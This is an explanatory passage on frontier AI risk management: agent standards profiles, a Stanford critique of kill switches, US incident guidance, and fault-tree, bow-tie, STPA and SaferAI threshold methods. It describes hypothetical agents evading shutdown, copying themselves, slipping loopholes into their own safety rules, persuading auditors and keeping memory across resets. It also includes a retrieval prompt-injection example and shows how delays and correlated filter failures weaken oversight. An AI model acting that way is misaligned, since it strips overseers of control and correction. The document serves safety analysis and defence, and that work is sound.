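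The researchers also ask companies to record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did. An auditor could then see, for example, that a company had considered delaying a release and rejected the idea.

Both versions of the profile came with a trial in which the researchers applied draft guidance to existing foundation models. The trial for version 1.1 used newer models and appeared as a separate document. Because these trials were retrospective, they could help find instructions that were unclear or hard to apply, but they could not show whether following the profile would have led a developer to build or release a model differently.

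### The profile for AI agents

The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues at Berkeley, covers AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. According to the digital advertising news site PPC Land (2026), the researchers think existing frameworks focus too much on the model. An agent's risks also depend on the tools it can use and the other agents it works with.

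Some of the added risks come from agents passing information to each other. One agent can build on another's mistake, and malicious instructions can spread between agents like a computer worm. An agent with a long-term memory may leak personal data from an earlier task. A group of agents may cause harm even if each one passed its safety tests, so the researchers want red teams to test agents together.

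The most extensive advice is about loss of control. Agents may act faster than people can respond, interfere with attempts to shut them down, or copy themselves and acquire resources. An agent that helps draft its own safety rules may also quietly promote rules with loopholes.

The safeguards depend partly on how independent the agent is. The profile has six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person is in direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. A coding assistant that suggests one line at a time would be near the bottom, and an agent that receives a bug report and installs its own fix overnight would be near the top. At L4 and L5, companies should have emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and a system for managing permissions.

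The researchers apply the rule of least privilege, which the 2022 guidance borrowed from cybersecurity, to an agent's permissions to use tools and see personal data. They also want companies to secure the ways agents delegate work, and a person to approve any communication with the outside world.

Logs should automatically record the agent's interactions with systems, tools and data. PPC Land reports that the researchers recognise that a complete record of what an agent does can also reveal what its users do. They advise companies to log only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypt the logs, and set a limit on how long they keep them. But investigators may not know which details matter until after an incident.

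The researchers want certain events to trigger a shutdown automatically, such as an agent gaining access to data outside its authorised scope. The company should decide in advance which events call for a complete shutdown and which for a partial one, such as withdrawing one of the agent's permissions. People should still be able to stop the agent manually as a last resort. The company should also prevent the agent from getting around the shutdown, and find the cause of the problem before turning the agent back on.

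### The Stanford critique

*Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a March 2026 post from Stanford Law School, describes the profile as the most comprehensive public framework for managing the risks of agents, but argues that its controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". An agent that can subvert oversight may also be able to subvert the checkpoints, permissions and kill switches that are supposed to restrain it. The post promotes a rival catalogue of 48 controls, so its author has a stake in the argument.

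The charge is wrong if taken literally. The Berkeley researchers call for safeguards against agents that try to avoid shutdown, as the critic acknowledges. They also recommend that companies treat an agent as untrusted and confine it to a closely monitored environment if people cannot see enough of its reasoning. Evaluators should begin with protections outside the model's reasoning, where an agent cannot get around a rule simply by arguing against it.

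The critic's charge is more convincing when narrowed to the claim that guidance should specify mechanisms as well as duties. "Prevent the agent from circumventing shutdown" is a duty, and an engineer still has to work out how to fulfill it. One mechanism would be to run the shutdown program on a separate machine for which the agent has no password.

The critic also objects to checkpoints that depend on how long an agent has worked unsupervised or how many requests it has sent to other software. If a check comes after 50 requests, the agent could delete a database on the twelfth. This is a good objection to counting requests, but PPC Land describes other checks in the profile that take place before the agent acts, including a check of the agent's plan and human approval of outside communications.

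The Stanford Law School critic's best point is that an agent may give tasks and access keys to other agents, which could keep working after the company stops the first one. The Berkeley researchers do recommend securing delegation and restricting access, but a company could use these measures to stop the other agents only if it knew which agents existed and which keys they held. The critic would add limits on how much agents can spend and how often they can act, so that they do less damage before anyone needs a kill switch. Another control would undo an agent's changes and isolate it after an interruption.

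The last objection is that fixed permissions do not suit an agent that picks up new tools and tasks as it works. The critic proposes checking each action against an approved list and trying some actions in a dry run first. But someone has to write that list in advance too, which still requires predicting what the agent should be allowed to do. The post cites no tests of the 48 controls, so although they are more specific than some of the profile's advice, it is unclear whether they would stop a capable agent.

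US agencies later published guidance that addresses part of the criticism. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the NSA (the signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the cybersecurity agency), contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. (NIST's recent documents use "super intelligence", or SI, where older ones used "AI".) The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the developers' security.

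Several of the practices are concrete enough for an engineer to follow. Developers should use each piece of computing infrastructure only once where possible, limit agents to approved network addresses, and route all traffic through a monitored gateway. They should pay particular attention to any way someone or something could copy the model's parameters. They should have people and AI systems attack these controls before relying on them. After an incident, they should check that the containment works before letting the agent resume.

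NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's limits. The definition excludes actions caused by an attacker. If an attacker hid text in a code library that made a coding agent leak passwords, the leak would not count as a control incident, though it could still be a cybersecurity incident. A company that counted only control incidents would miss some of the harm its agents did.

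### NIST's own profiles and the revision

NIST released its own profile for generative AI, which covers systems that produce text, images and other content, on 26 July 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The Berkeley researchers copied parts of it into version 1.1 of their profile, including guidance on setting minimum thresholds for approving deployment, planning how to halt a project that poses unacceptable risk, and checking periodically whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

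In the same year, NIST drafted AI 800-1, guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models. "Dual-use" means a model has both beneficial and dangerous applications, and Barrett and colleagues treat "dual-use foundation model" as roughly equivalent to "frontier model". They cite the draft as a resource on getting feedback from people outside the company. They also direct developers to an executive order that required companies to report the results of red teaming on such models. The White House rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the same month version 1.1 of the profile came out, so that part of the profile was out of date almost immediately.

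NIST returned to measuring misuse risk in November 2026, when it asked for comments on its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. It is a more useful measure of misuse risk than a model's exam score, because a model can know a lot about a dangerous subject without giving people much practical help.

Much of NIST's other work in 2026 concerned agents. *Managing Agentic AI in Real‑World Use*, published by a law firm on Wiley Connect, describes an AI Agent Standards Initiative and a related project on agent identity and authorisation. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on this subject. Reliable identities would help with the Stanford critic's point about delegation, since a company has to identify a helper agent before it can withdraw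 that agent's access.

In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments due by 18 December. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people. It lists unfinished work, including creating resources to help model developers prepare for incidents and dividing responsibility more clearly among developers, deployers and users.

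NIST is revising the main framework as well. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This could affect guidance on catastrophic risk, because the Berkeley researchers put their advice on who should look for misuse, including security, legal and sales staff, under Govern 3.1, part of NIST's category on workforce diversity. If NIST removed that category, the researchers would have to move the advice.

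In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The draft keeps the four functions, so the structure of the Berkeley profiles should still fit, but the researchers would have to check each numbered outcome against the new text.

### An annex for auditors

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that sets security standards for cloud computing, wants independent auditors to be able to test safeguards against catastrophic risks. It announced the project in April in *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), which criticises many existing controls as too abstract to validate. The Stanford critic made a similar complaint.

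The annex will extend the alliance's catalogue of AI controls. The project team plans to pick the controls that matter most for catastrophic risks, write new ones to fill gaps, and specify the evidence and tests for each. The evidence could include an agent's activity logs, red-team results and records of incident drills. Auditors might test whether an agent can bypass human approval, or whether a kill switch still works under pressure.

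The schedule allowed June to September 2026 for writing the controls and the rest of the year for developing the tests. Trials with AI labs, cloud providers and other businesses are due in the first half of 2027. Companies' results would start to appear in a public registry in the second half.

Tests like these would give customers and regulators better evidence than a company's own statement that it has a kill switch. But one of the alliance's examples is "verifying that human-in-the-loop controls cannot be bypassed", and no finite number of tests can verify that. Suppose one in 200 attempts to bypass a control would succeed. An auditor who made 300 independent attempts would have about a 22% chance of seeing no failures (0.995³⁰⁰). An agent that made 1,000 such attempts in ordinary use would have a 99% chance of bypassing the control at least once. The calculation assumes that the auditor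 tries the same kinds of attack as the agent would, which is hard to ensure if the agent is better at finding weaknesses than the auditor.

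## Hazard-analysis methods from aviation and nuclear power applied to AI

Testers can measure how often a safeguard fails against the attacks they try, but they first have to know which safeguards and attacks matter. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power learn this partly through hazard analysis, working out in advance how a system could cause harm. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews such methods for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does at least as well as people on a wide range of mental tasks.

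### Choosing from a hundred techniques

Koessler and Schuett started with an international standard, IEC 31010, and looked for more techniques in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biology laboratories. They found more than 100 and chose ten.

They left out techniques that cover only a company's own losses or that neglect rare, extreme events. They also left out many techniques for checking hardware, and those for keeping people reliable at routine tasks. From the rest, they favoured techniques that deal with interactions between events, combine the views of different experts or help people think about the future. They mostly preferred qualitative techniques because the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate.

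| Grade | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Strongly recommended | Risk taxonomies, which sort known risks and expose gaps; the Delphi technique, in which experts make separate forecasts, read each other's reasons and revise; risk matrices, which plot likelihood against severity |
| Recommended | Scenario analysis; fishbone diagrams, which trace a risk back to its causes; causal maps; bow-tie diagrams |
| Encouraged | Cross-impact analysis, which estimates how one event changes the likelihood of others; system-theoretic process analysis (STPA); checklists |

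STPA takes much longer to learn and apply than bow-ties, so Koessler and Schuett advise companies to start with bow-ties and use STPA for complex issues. For rare risks, they suggest a risk matrix that replaces likelihood with vulnerability, which a company can judge from the quality of its safeguards.

Some of their exclusions now look dated. They knew of no routine task at an AI company that could lead to catastrophe if someone did it badly. They said companies should reconsider the human-reliability techniques if staff began overseeing dangerous AI systems, and the hardware techniques if one AI system began guarding another. Developers now use automated monitors and human reviewers to watch their internal agents, according to the public documents that Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues reviewed in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

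### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works backwards through its causes. Causes meet at an AND gate if all of them have to happen, and at an OR gate if one is enough. An event tree works forwards from an initial event and splits at each safeguard into one branch where it works and one where it fails.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) assigns probabilities to the branches. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate how likely various sequences of events are to damage a reactor's core. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) note in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that some aviation safety requirements allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so engineers can't check this by flying one aircraft and have to calculate the rate of catastrophic failure from the failure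 rates of the parts.

Suppose the company with the coding model wants to know how often an attacker gets help with malware. It has one filter on requests and another on answers. It also has an old version of the service that lacks filters. All the numbers in this fault tree are invented:

- **A harmful answer reaches the attacker (OR)**
  - **Both filters miss the attack (AND)**
    - The request filter misses it: 10%
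    - The answer filter misses it: 10%
  - **The attack comes through the old service:** 0.5%

If the filters fail independently, 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks get past both. The OR gate then gives 1 − (0.99 × 0.995), or about 1.5%.

Now suppose both filters rest on the same underlying model, so the same tricks may fool both. They could then both miss up to 10% of attacks, which would raise the total risk sevenfold, to about 10.5%. This is the maximum because the filters cannot both miss an attack more often than either one misses it. Testing each filter separately would not reveal the increase, because each would get the same score as before.

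The fault tree therefore leads to a requirement to run the same attacks through the two filters and measure how many get past both. A checklist with separate boxes for the request and answer filters would not reveal the problem.

### When layers fail together

The same problem affects any developer that relies on defence in depth. Google DeepMind does so explicitly in its approach to misuse, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out.

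Reliability engineers describe cases between full independence and full overlap with a "beta factor", the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. Suppose the two filters each miss 10% of attacks and the beta factor is 10%. Then 1% of attacks get past both filters because of the common cause, and another 0.8% (9% × 9%) get past because of separate failures. The total is about 1.8%, nearly double the 1% for independent filters.

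A third filter with the same weakness would reduce this to about 1.1%. Adding more filters like these could never bring it below 1%, because the common cause makes them all fail. At that point, the company would do better to remove the common cause than to add another filter.

Some evidence suggests that real defences overlap much more than this. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study that tested seven defences around one open-weight model against an attacker that adapted to them. In all 15 measurable pairs, the defences tended to fail on the same attacks, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. With correlations in that range, two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss about 4% to 8%.

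When the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, most of the correlation between different kinds of defence disappeared. They could not tell whether the defences had a common weakness or some attacks were harder for all of them. The residual risk is the same either way, but the remedy may differ. Replacing one of the models might fix a common weakness, while hard attacks would need better defences.

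Using models from different developers does not guarantee independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. Different models are probably still worth using, but an engineer should not multiply their failure rates without testing them together.

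### A workbook for AI risks

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted PRA into a workbook for general-purpose AI. Assessors go through the system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they consider what could happen if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They look for harm the system could cause by doing something dangerous well, not only by making mistakes.

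Assessors then break each scenario into steps that are easier to estimate. In a simple version, they multiply the probability that the model has a dangerous ability, the probability that someone would misuse it if the model had it, and the probability that the misuse would cause harm. With invented values of 50%, 10% and 1%, the result is 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

Assessors using the workbook choose from nine bands of likelihood and six levels of severity, so they do not need such exact figures. The likelihood bands run from about one in ten or more down to less than one in a trillion. If team members disagree widely, they compare their assumptions and may revise their estimates. The team then uses the highest remaining estimate to avoid understating the risk.

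The final report card also shows the highest risk level in each area rather than an average, so that many mild scenarios don't hide a severe one. But an area with fifty moderate risks gets the same score as an area with only one, so readers also need the workbook's separate count of scenarios at each level.

One example is an assistant that automatically adds outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions to send private data to an outsider. The assistant later retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question and follows the instructions. Tracing these steps shows that the company needs a safeguard between retrieving a document and acting on it, such as a rule that retrieved text can never authorise sending data. A checklist item about filtering users' requests would miss this attack, because the user's request was innocent.

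The workbook was still an alpha version in early user testing when the paper came out. Experts who reviewed the method liked how it broke down complex scenarios, and suggested adding exercises to help assessors calibrate their judgement. Their feedback suggests that people find the method useful, but it is not evidence that the estimates are accurate.

### Can the method work without good numbers?

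PRA works best when engineers know how often each part fails and the parts do not change, but AI systems rarely meet either condition. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot easily divide a neural network into parts the way they can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers. They compare modelling modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

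Attackers also change the probabilities. The hypothetical fault tree assumes that one attack in 200 comes through the old service, but once attackers learn that the service has no filters, most of them may use it.

The problem is worse for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably limit or stop what an AI system does. Carlucci and colleagues point out that there is no established way to break such an event into steps with probabilities, and no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate. They decided against ranking the hazards they found, because estimates of likelihood and severity based on public information would look more solid than they were. (SaferAI does use numerical risk models for cyberattacks, where there is more data.)

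Wisakanto and colleagues reply that rough estimates with written assumptions are still easier to examine and challenge than unexplained intuitions. The filter example supports this. If each filter misses 20% of attacks instead of 10%, the pair misses 4% when the failures are independent and 20% when they overlap completely. The company still has good reason to test for overlap.

This reply justifies drawing the tree, but the company would still need good evidence for every number in the calculation before it could use the 1.5% total to show that its residual risk was below its risk tolerance.

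### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram combines a fault tree and an event tree. The unwanted event goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Analysts put preventive safeguards between the causes and the event, and damage-limiting safeguards between the event and its consequences. More detailed versions also show what could make each safeguard fail and what maintenance or audits it needs.

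Koessler and Schuett give the example of a model copying itself during or just after training. It might have access to the training software or extra hardware, or it might persuade someone to grant it. A company could guard against this by isolating the machines from networks and requiring several people to approve access.

If the model copied itself anyway, the off switch might not stop the copies, and the company might not know whether it had found them all. The right-hand side of the diagram therefore leads to a requirement for automatic copy detection and a response plan. A company that only checked whether it had an off switch could overlook that the switch would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

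Bow-tie diagrams are quick to draw, but they often record only what people already know. They also ignore interactions between causes, consequences and safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues decided against using them for loss of control because control may be lost gradually, with no single event to put in the middle of the diagram.

Analysts can find ideas for what to put in these diagrams in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of ways that general-purpose AI can create risk and ways to manage it. It covers model development, testing, agents, deployment, cybersecurity and effects on society. The catalogue is in the public domain, so anyone writing a standard can copy from it. It marks measures that are still experimental and notes that some measures can create risks of their own.

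Gipiškis and colleagues designed the list of risk sources to also work as a checklist, but they warn that it is not exhaustive. The entries describe measures without specifying when to use them. Analysts still have to work out how the entries relate to each other, including whether one risk could defeat the safeguard against another.

### Unsafe commands and missing feedback

Fault trees and bow-ties mostly trace harm to something that fails. STPA is designed to find cases where every part works as intended but the system is still unsafe. Analysts treat the system as a set of controllers, which can be people, teams or programs, that give commands and receive feedback. Harm can occur if, for example, a command comes too late or a controller's model of the situation is wrong.

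Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a hypothetical research agent inside an AI company. The agent could write code and browse the web, and the company did not know whether it was trustworthy. Other models and a human auditor checked its work. The analysis had four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid and the situations that could lead to them. Mylius focused on the theft of company secrets, which could happen if the agent sent sensitive data outside.
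2. Draw a diagram of who or what gives each command, and what feedback comes back.
3. Go through each command and consider four ways it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur, and turn the causes into safety requirements.

The third step is the most distinctive. The table shows how it applies to two of the commands.

| Problem | Shut down the agent | Reset the agent's memory |
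|---|---|---|
| The command is missing or has no effect | Nobody shuts the agent down during a leak | Some of the memory survives the reset |
| The command itself causes a problem | Staff shut the agent down when there was no leak | The reset interrupts a complex task |
| The timing is wrong | The shutdown comes too late | The agent has already carried knowledge into another task |
| The duration is wrong | The agent stays off for longer than necessary | Not applicable |

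In one scenario, the security staff notice a leak but lack the authority to overrule research managers who want to finish a project. In another, a software bug leaves part of the agent's memory in place after a reset, and nothing checks whether the reset worked. The company would therefore need an automatic check after every reset, and would also need to check the agent's files, where the agent could leave notes for itself. Even with these problems, the company could truthfully answer "yes" to a checklist question about whether it resets the agent's memory.

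The auditor could also fail, since the agent might persuade them that suspicious work was safe. Mylius traces this to two causes, a channel that exposes the auditor to the agent's arguments and the lack of a second check on the auditor's decisions. The company could fix both.

Mylius compared the results with a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The sketch was not meant to be complete, so the comparison does not show that STPA finds more hazards than a good brainstorming session would. According to Koessler and Schuett, STPA's inventors claim that it finds more causes of harm than other techniques, but it may just find different ones.

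The method may take less work than it seems. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects that, if discovered earlier, would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. But the engineers were studying ordinary service failures, which are easier to define than misbehaviour by an AI model.

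A team without experience of AI hazards might struggle with the fourth step. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of AI-related prompts to help. (The lead author is not the Barrett of the Berkeley guidance.) The prompts cover how a controller makes decisions, what it believes about the system, and problems with sensors and delays, but they do not yet fully cover groups of agents or systems that improve themselves.

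### Delays, missing owners and gradual drift

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and two related methods to study coding agents inside a typical frontier AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One hazard was that a command to stop an agent might arrive only after the agent had done something harmful. Monitoring in their reconstruction was delayed by 30 minutes. If an agent took one action every ten seconds (a hypothetical rate), the agent would take 180 actions before the monitor reported the first.

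The company needs a time limit for detecting a problem, deciding what to do and stopping the agent, and that limit must be shorter than the time the agent needs to cause serious harm. A faster kill switch would not be enough, because it shortens only the last step. If the harm could happen within seconds, the check has to come before the agent acts.

The second method examines plans for gaps in responsibility. In the published documents, Carlucci and colleagues found someone with the authority to expand where a company used a model, but nobody with matching authority to narrow it. They also found no named owner for reporting incidents or pausing a model. Companies may have assigned these jobs privately, but outsiders cannot check.

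Analysts use the third method to study how small, ordinary changes can add up. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, one set of policies determines what agents can access, how people review the agents' code and when monitors raise an alert. Staff might grant more exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything and give reviewers more code to check. Each decision could be reasonable on its own, but together they would weaken every layer of protection. Safeguards that use different models can therefore fail together if the same pressures lead people to relax them all.

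Carlucci and colleagues recommend regular measurements to detect this drift, which a written policy would not reveal. These include the time from an alert to an intervention, the number and age of exceptions to access rules, and the amount of agent-written code compared with reviewers' capacity. They also warn that monitors tuned to one model may be badly matched to its successor. A company could require staff to retest the monitors before switching models.

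These findings are hypotheses about how real companies might fail. Carlucci and colleagues could not confirm that the problems occur in practice, and other analysts might have drawn the system differently. Their method for studying drift also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades monitoring.

Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and caution that this can skew which ones people consider. This could create another shared weakness if the same model helps list an agent's hazards and runs the agent. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls and reports released with unresolved errors. A company that uses such a tool should therefore log every model call and block reports that still contain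 known errors.

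## SaferAI's method for turning a risk tolerance into measurable thresholds

Hazard analysis can show an engineer where a system needs a safeguard, but not how well the safeguard has to work. That depends on the risk tolerance, which NIST leaves each organisation to define. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (February 2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at the research group SaferAI, set out a way to turn a tolerance into targets that engineers can measure.

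A developer first sets its risk tolerance. It then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, with a probability for each step. It uses the risk model to derive pairs of thresholds. One threshold in each pair applies to a key risk indicator (KRI), a measurable stand-in for the size of a risk, such as a score on a hacking test. The other applies to a key control indicator (KCI), a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they block.

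If the AI model reaches the KRI threshold, the safeguards have to reach the KCI threshold. If they can't, the developer must pause development until they can.

### Setting the tolerance

Campos and colleagues prefer a tolerance that combines probability and severity over a period of time, such as less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, a developer can describe a harmful scenario in words and put a number only on its probability. One of their examples allows up to a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At 10% a year, such an attack would probably happen within seven years. They use the figure only to illustrate the form of a tolerance and do not recommend it.

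SaferAI uses aviation as its model of a mature risk tolerance. By its account, the US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures, meaning those that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely, to less than one per billion flight hours. The limit is strict but not zero. A hypothetical fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would reach it with one such failure every 20 years.

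No regulator has set an equivalent risk tolerance for AI, so Campos and colleagues ask developers to set and publish their own for now, after consulting the public. They also ask developers to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

Tolerances that companies set separately can add up to more than society would accept. If ten companies each kept to a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10% a year. Each company would have to keep within a share of the total risk society would accept.

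The same problem arises inside a company. Campos and colleagues describe the risk tolerance as a budget that a developer divides among capabilities. A company that mainly wants to improve its model's coding might allocate most of the budget to cyberattack risk, leaving less for biological risks.

### How two quantities determine the third

The tolerance, the model's capabilities and the strength of the safeguards are linked, so fixing any two of them determines the third. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1% chance per year that its model enables a severe attack. Its risk model predicts 50 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success if there are no safeguards. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

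Without safeguards, an average of one attack a year would succeed, and the chance of at least one success would be about 64%. If the safeguards stop a share *s* of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the yearly risk is:

1 − (1 − 0.02 × (1 − *s*))⁵⁰

To bring this down to 1%, the safeguards have to stop about 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. A company with a weaker model that gave each attempt only a 1% chance of success would have to stop about 98%, so it could let through twice as large a share of these attacks.

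The calculation also works in other directions. If the company's safeguards can stop only 95% of would-be successes, it can stay within its tolerance only with a model that gives attackers no more than a 0.4% chance of success per attempt. Campos and colleagues think this is the usual situation, because developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks and can mainly adjust how capable they make the model. If the company has already released the stronger model with the 95% safeguards, the yearly risk is about 4.9%, regardless of the tolerance set in its policy.

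The answer depends on how accurate the inputs are. The table shows what would happen to a company that built its safeguards to stop 99% and then found that one of its estimates was wrong.

| What the company got wrong | Actual yearly risk | Share the safeguards should have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 99% |
| There are 500 attempts a year, not 50 | 9.5% | 99.9% |
| Each attempt has a 6% chance of success, not 2% | 3% | 99.7% |
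| The safeguards stop 95%, not 99% | 4.9% | 99% |

Errors in the estimates also multiply together. If both the number of attempts and the chance of success were wrong in this way, the yearly risk would be about 26%.

The company might also overestimate its safeguards by assuming that its filters fail independently. With the 10% beta factor from the earlier filter example, the pair would stop about 98.2% of attacks instead of 99%, and the yearly risk would be 1.8%, nearly double the tolerance. Testers would have to run about 300 attacks against the two filters together, with none getting through, to be 95% confident that the pair stops at least 99%.

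### Three kinds of safeguard

Campos and colleagues give one example of a complete pair of thresholds, which they label fictional. It uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, the developer must maintain "security level 3" on a scale of protection against theft, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They did not derive these numbers from a risk model, and they acknowledge that linking thresholds to a level of risk is still difficult.

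In the example, security level 3 makes the model harder to steal, but a paying customer could still use the model to attack someone. A developer would need further thresholds for misuse by customers, and the framework provides for them by dividing safeguards into three kinds.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Examples | Possible key control indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Control who can get hold of the model, and what an AI agent can get hold of | Isolated storage for the model's parameters; lists of approved software; programmes against insider threats | A security level, which outside auditors check |
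| Deployment | Limit misuse and accidents when people use the model | Filters on inputs and outputs; safety training; customer checks | Score on a test of jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), or the number of successful jailbreaks a month |
| Assurance | Provide positive evidence that a dangerously capable model will not cause harm | Tools that reliably detect deception inside a model; mathematical proofs | Share of the model's components whose workings researchers can explain accurately |

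The deployment indicators fit the calculation best because the share of attacks blocked can go directly into the formula. Monthly jailbreak counts are less reliable because they include only the jailbreaks that someone noticed, so the count would fall if a company's monitoring got worse.

Assurance is the hardest to measure. Researchers could, for example, explain 95% of a model's components and still miss deception in the other 5%. Developers need assurance once a model is so capable that tests can no longer show that it lacks dangerous abilities. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated an assurance process with strong guarantees for language models. They ask developers to have a credible plan for creating one and to state the plan's assumptions. Read strictly, however, their halt rule would require a developer whose model needed such a process to stop, even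 with a plan.

### Who decides, and when

Each risk has an owner, a senior manager responsible for keeping it below the tolerance. A separate executive, often called a chief risk officer, runs the risk management process and challenges the owners' decisions, but owns no risks. Outside auditors add technical expertise that the company's internal auditors may lack.

The reporting lines are similar to the three lines of defence in the Berkeley profiles, but numerical thresholds make the separation more important. A manager who wants to launch a model has a reason to estimate an attack's chance of success at 1% rather than 2%, because the lower estimate halves the factor by which safeguards must reduce the risk. Someone without a stake in the launch should check the estimate.

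Campos and colleagues also want companies to report incidents to regulators or industry bodies and to let staff report problems anonymously. The risk register would also record each risk's paired thresholds and its size before and after safeguards.

SaferAI would have developers do most of this work before the final training run. Strong containment takes a long time to build, and a company that waits until a model is nearly ready may compromise on safety to meet its release date. The developer can set the tolerance, build the risk models and choose the thresholds without the finished model. It can also predict which thresholds the new model will cross by using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used in training.

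That leaves two main tasks for the training and pre-release phase. One is to measure the KRIs, since the predictions may be wrong. The other is open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for risks outside the company's existing categories. SaferAI's example is a model that can take in very long documents. The developer may have assumed in its risk model that an AI can help with a biological weapon only if it learned the relevant facts in training, but a user could give this model those facts in a prompt. The developer would then have to revise the risk model and perhaps the thresholds.

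Monitoring continues after release, when the company can add indicators closer to actual harm, such as incidents in its usage logs.

### Putting numbers on AI-assisted cyberattacks

The February 2025 framework included no finished risk models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presented nine, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

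Each model estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. One model covers ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals steal and encrypt a firm's data and demand payment. Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, 10 groups make 200 attempts each per year, 6.4% of attempts succeed and each success does about $0.8 million in damage, for a total of about $102 million a year.

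The attackers have to complete every step, from breaking in to encrypting the files, so their chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step. Modest help with each step can therefore raise the overall chance a lot. In a hypothetical attack with eight steps, raising the chance of completing each one from 70% to 80% would nearly triple the chance of overall success, from about 6% to 17%.

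To estimate how much AI helps attackers, the researchers combined the judgement of nine cybersecurity experts with two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a collection of real software flaws from schemes that pay people to find them. The experts estimated each factor in the ransomware model for hypothetical attackers with an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. After a group discussion, they revised their answers.

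A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplied the values together. Repeating this many times produced a spread of possible damage. Because each calculation used only one expert's ranges, the estimates of a consistently pessimistic expert were not mixed with those of more optimistic experts.

The process cost $10,000 and took eight weeks for this one scenario, according to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play the part of five different experts. They also ran the simulated experts on small-business ransomware, with these results:

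| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| An AI that can solve all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the range for late 2025 is about 200 times the bottom. (The $103 million is the peak of a lopsided spread and the $102 million baseline is a simple multiplication, so their closeness does not mean that AI made no difference.)

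The human experts predicted much larger increases from AI than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times larger. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more, but that may only be because one language model simulating five people doesn't produce five independent opinions. The humans also made mistakes. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

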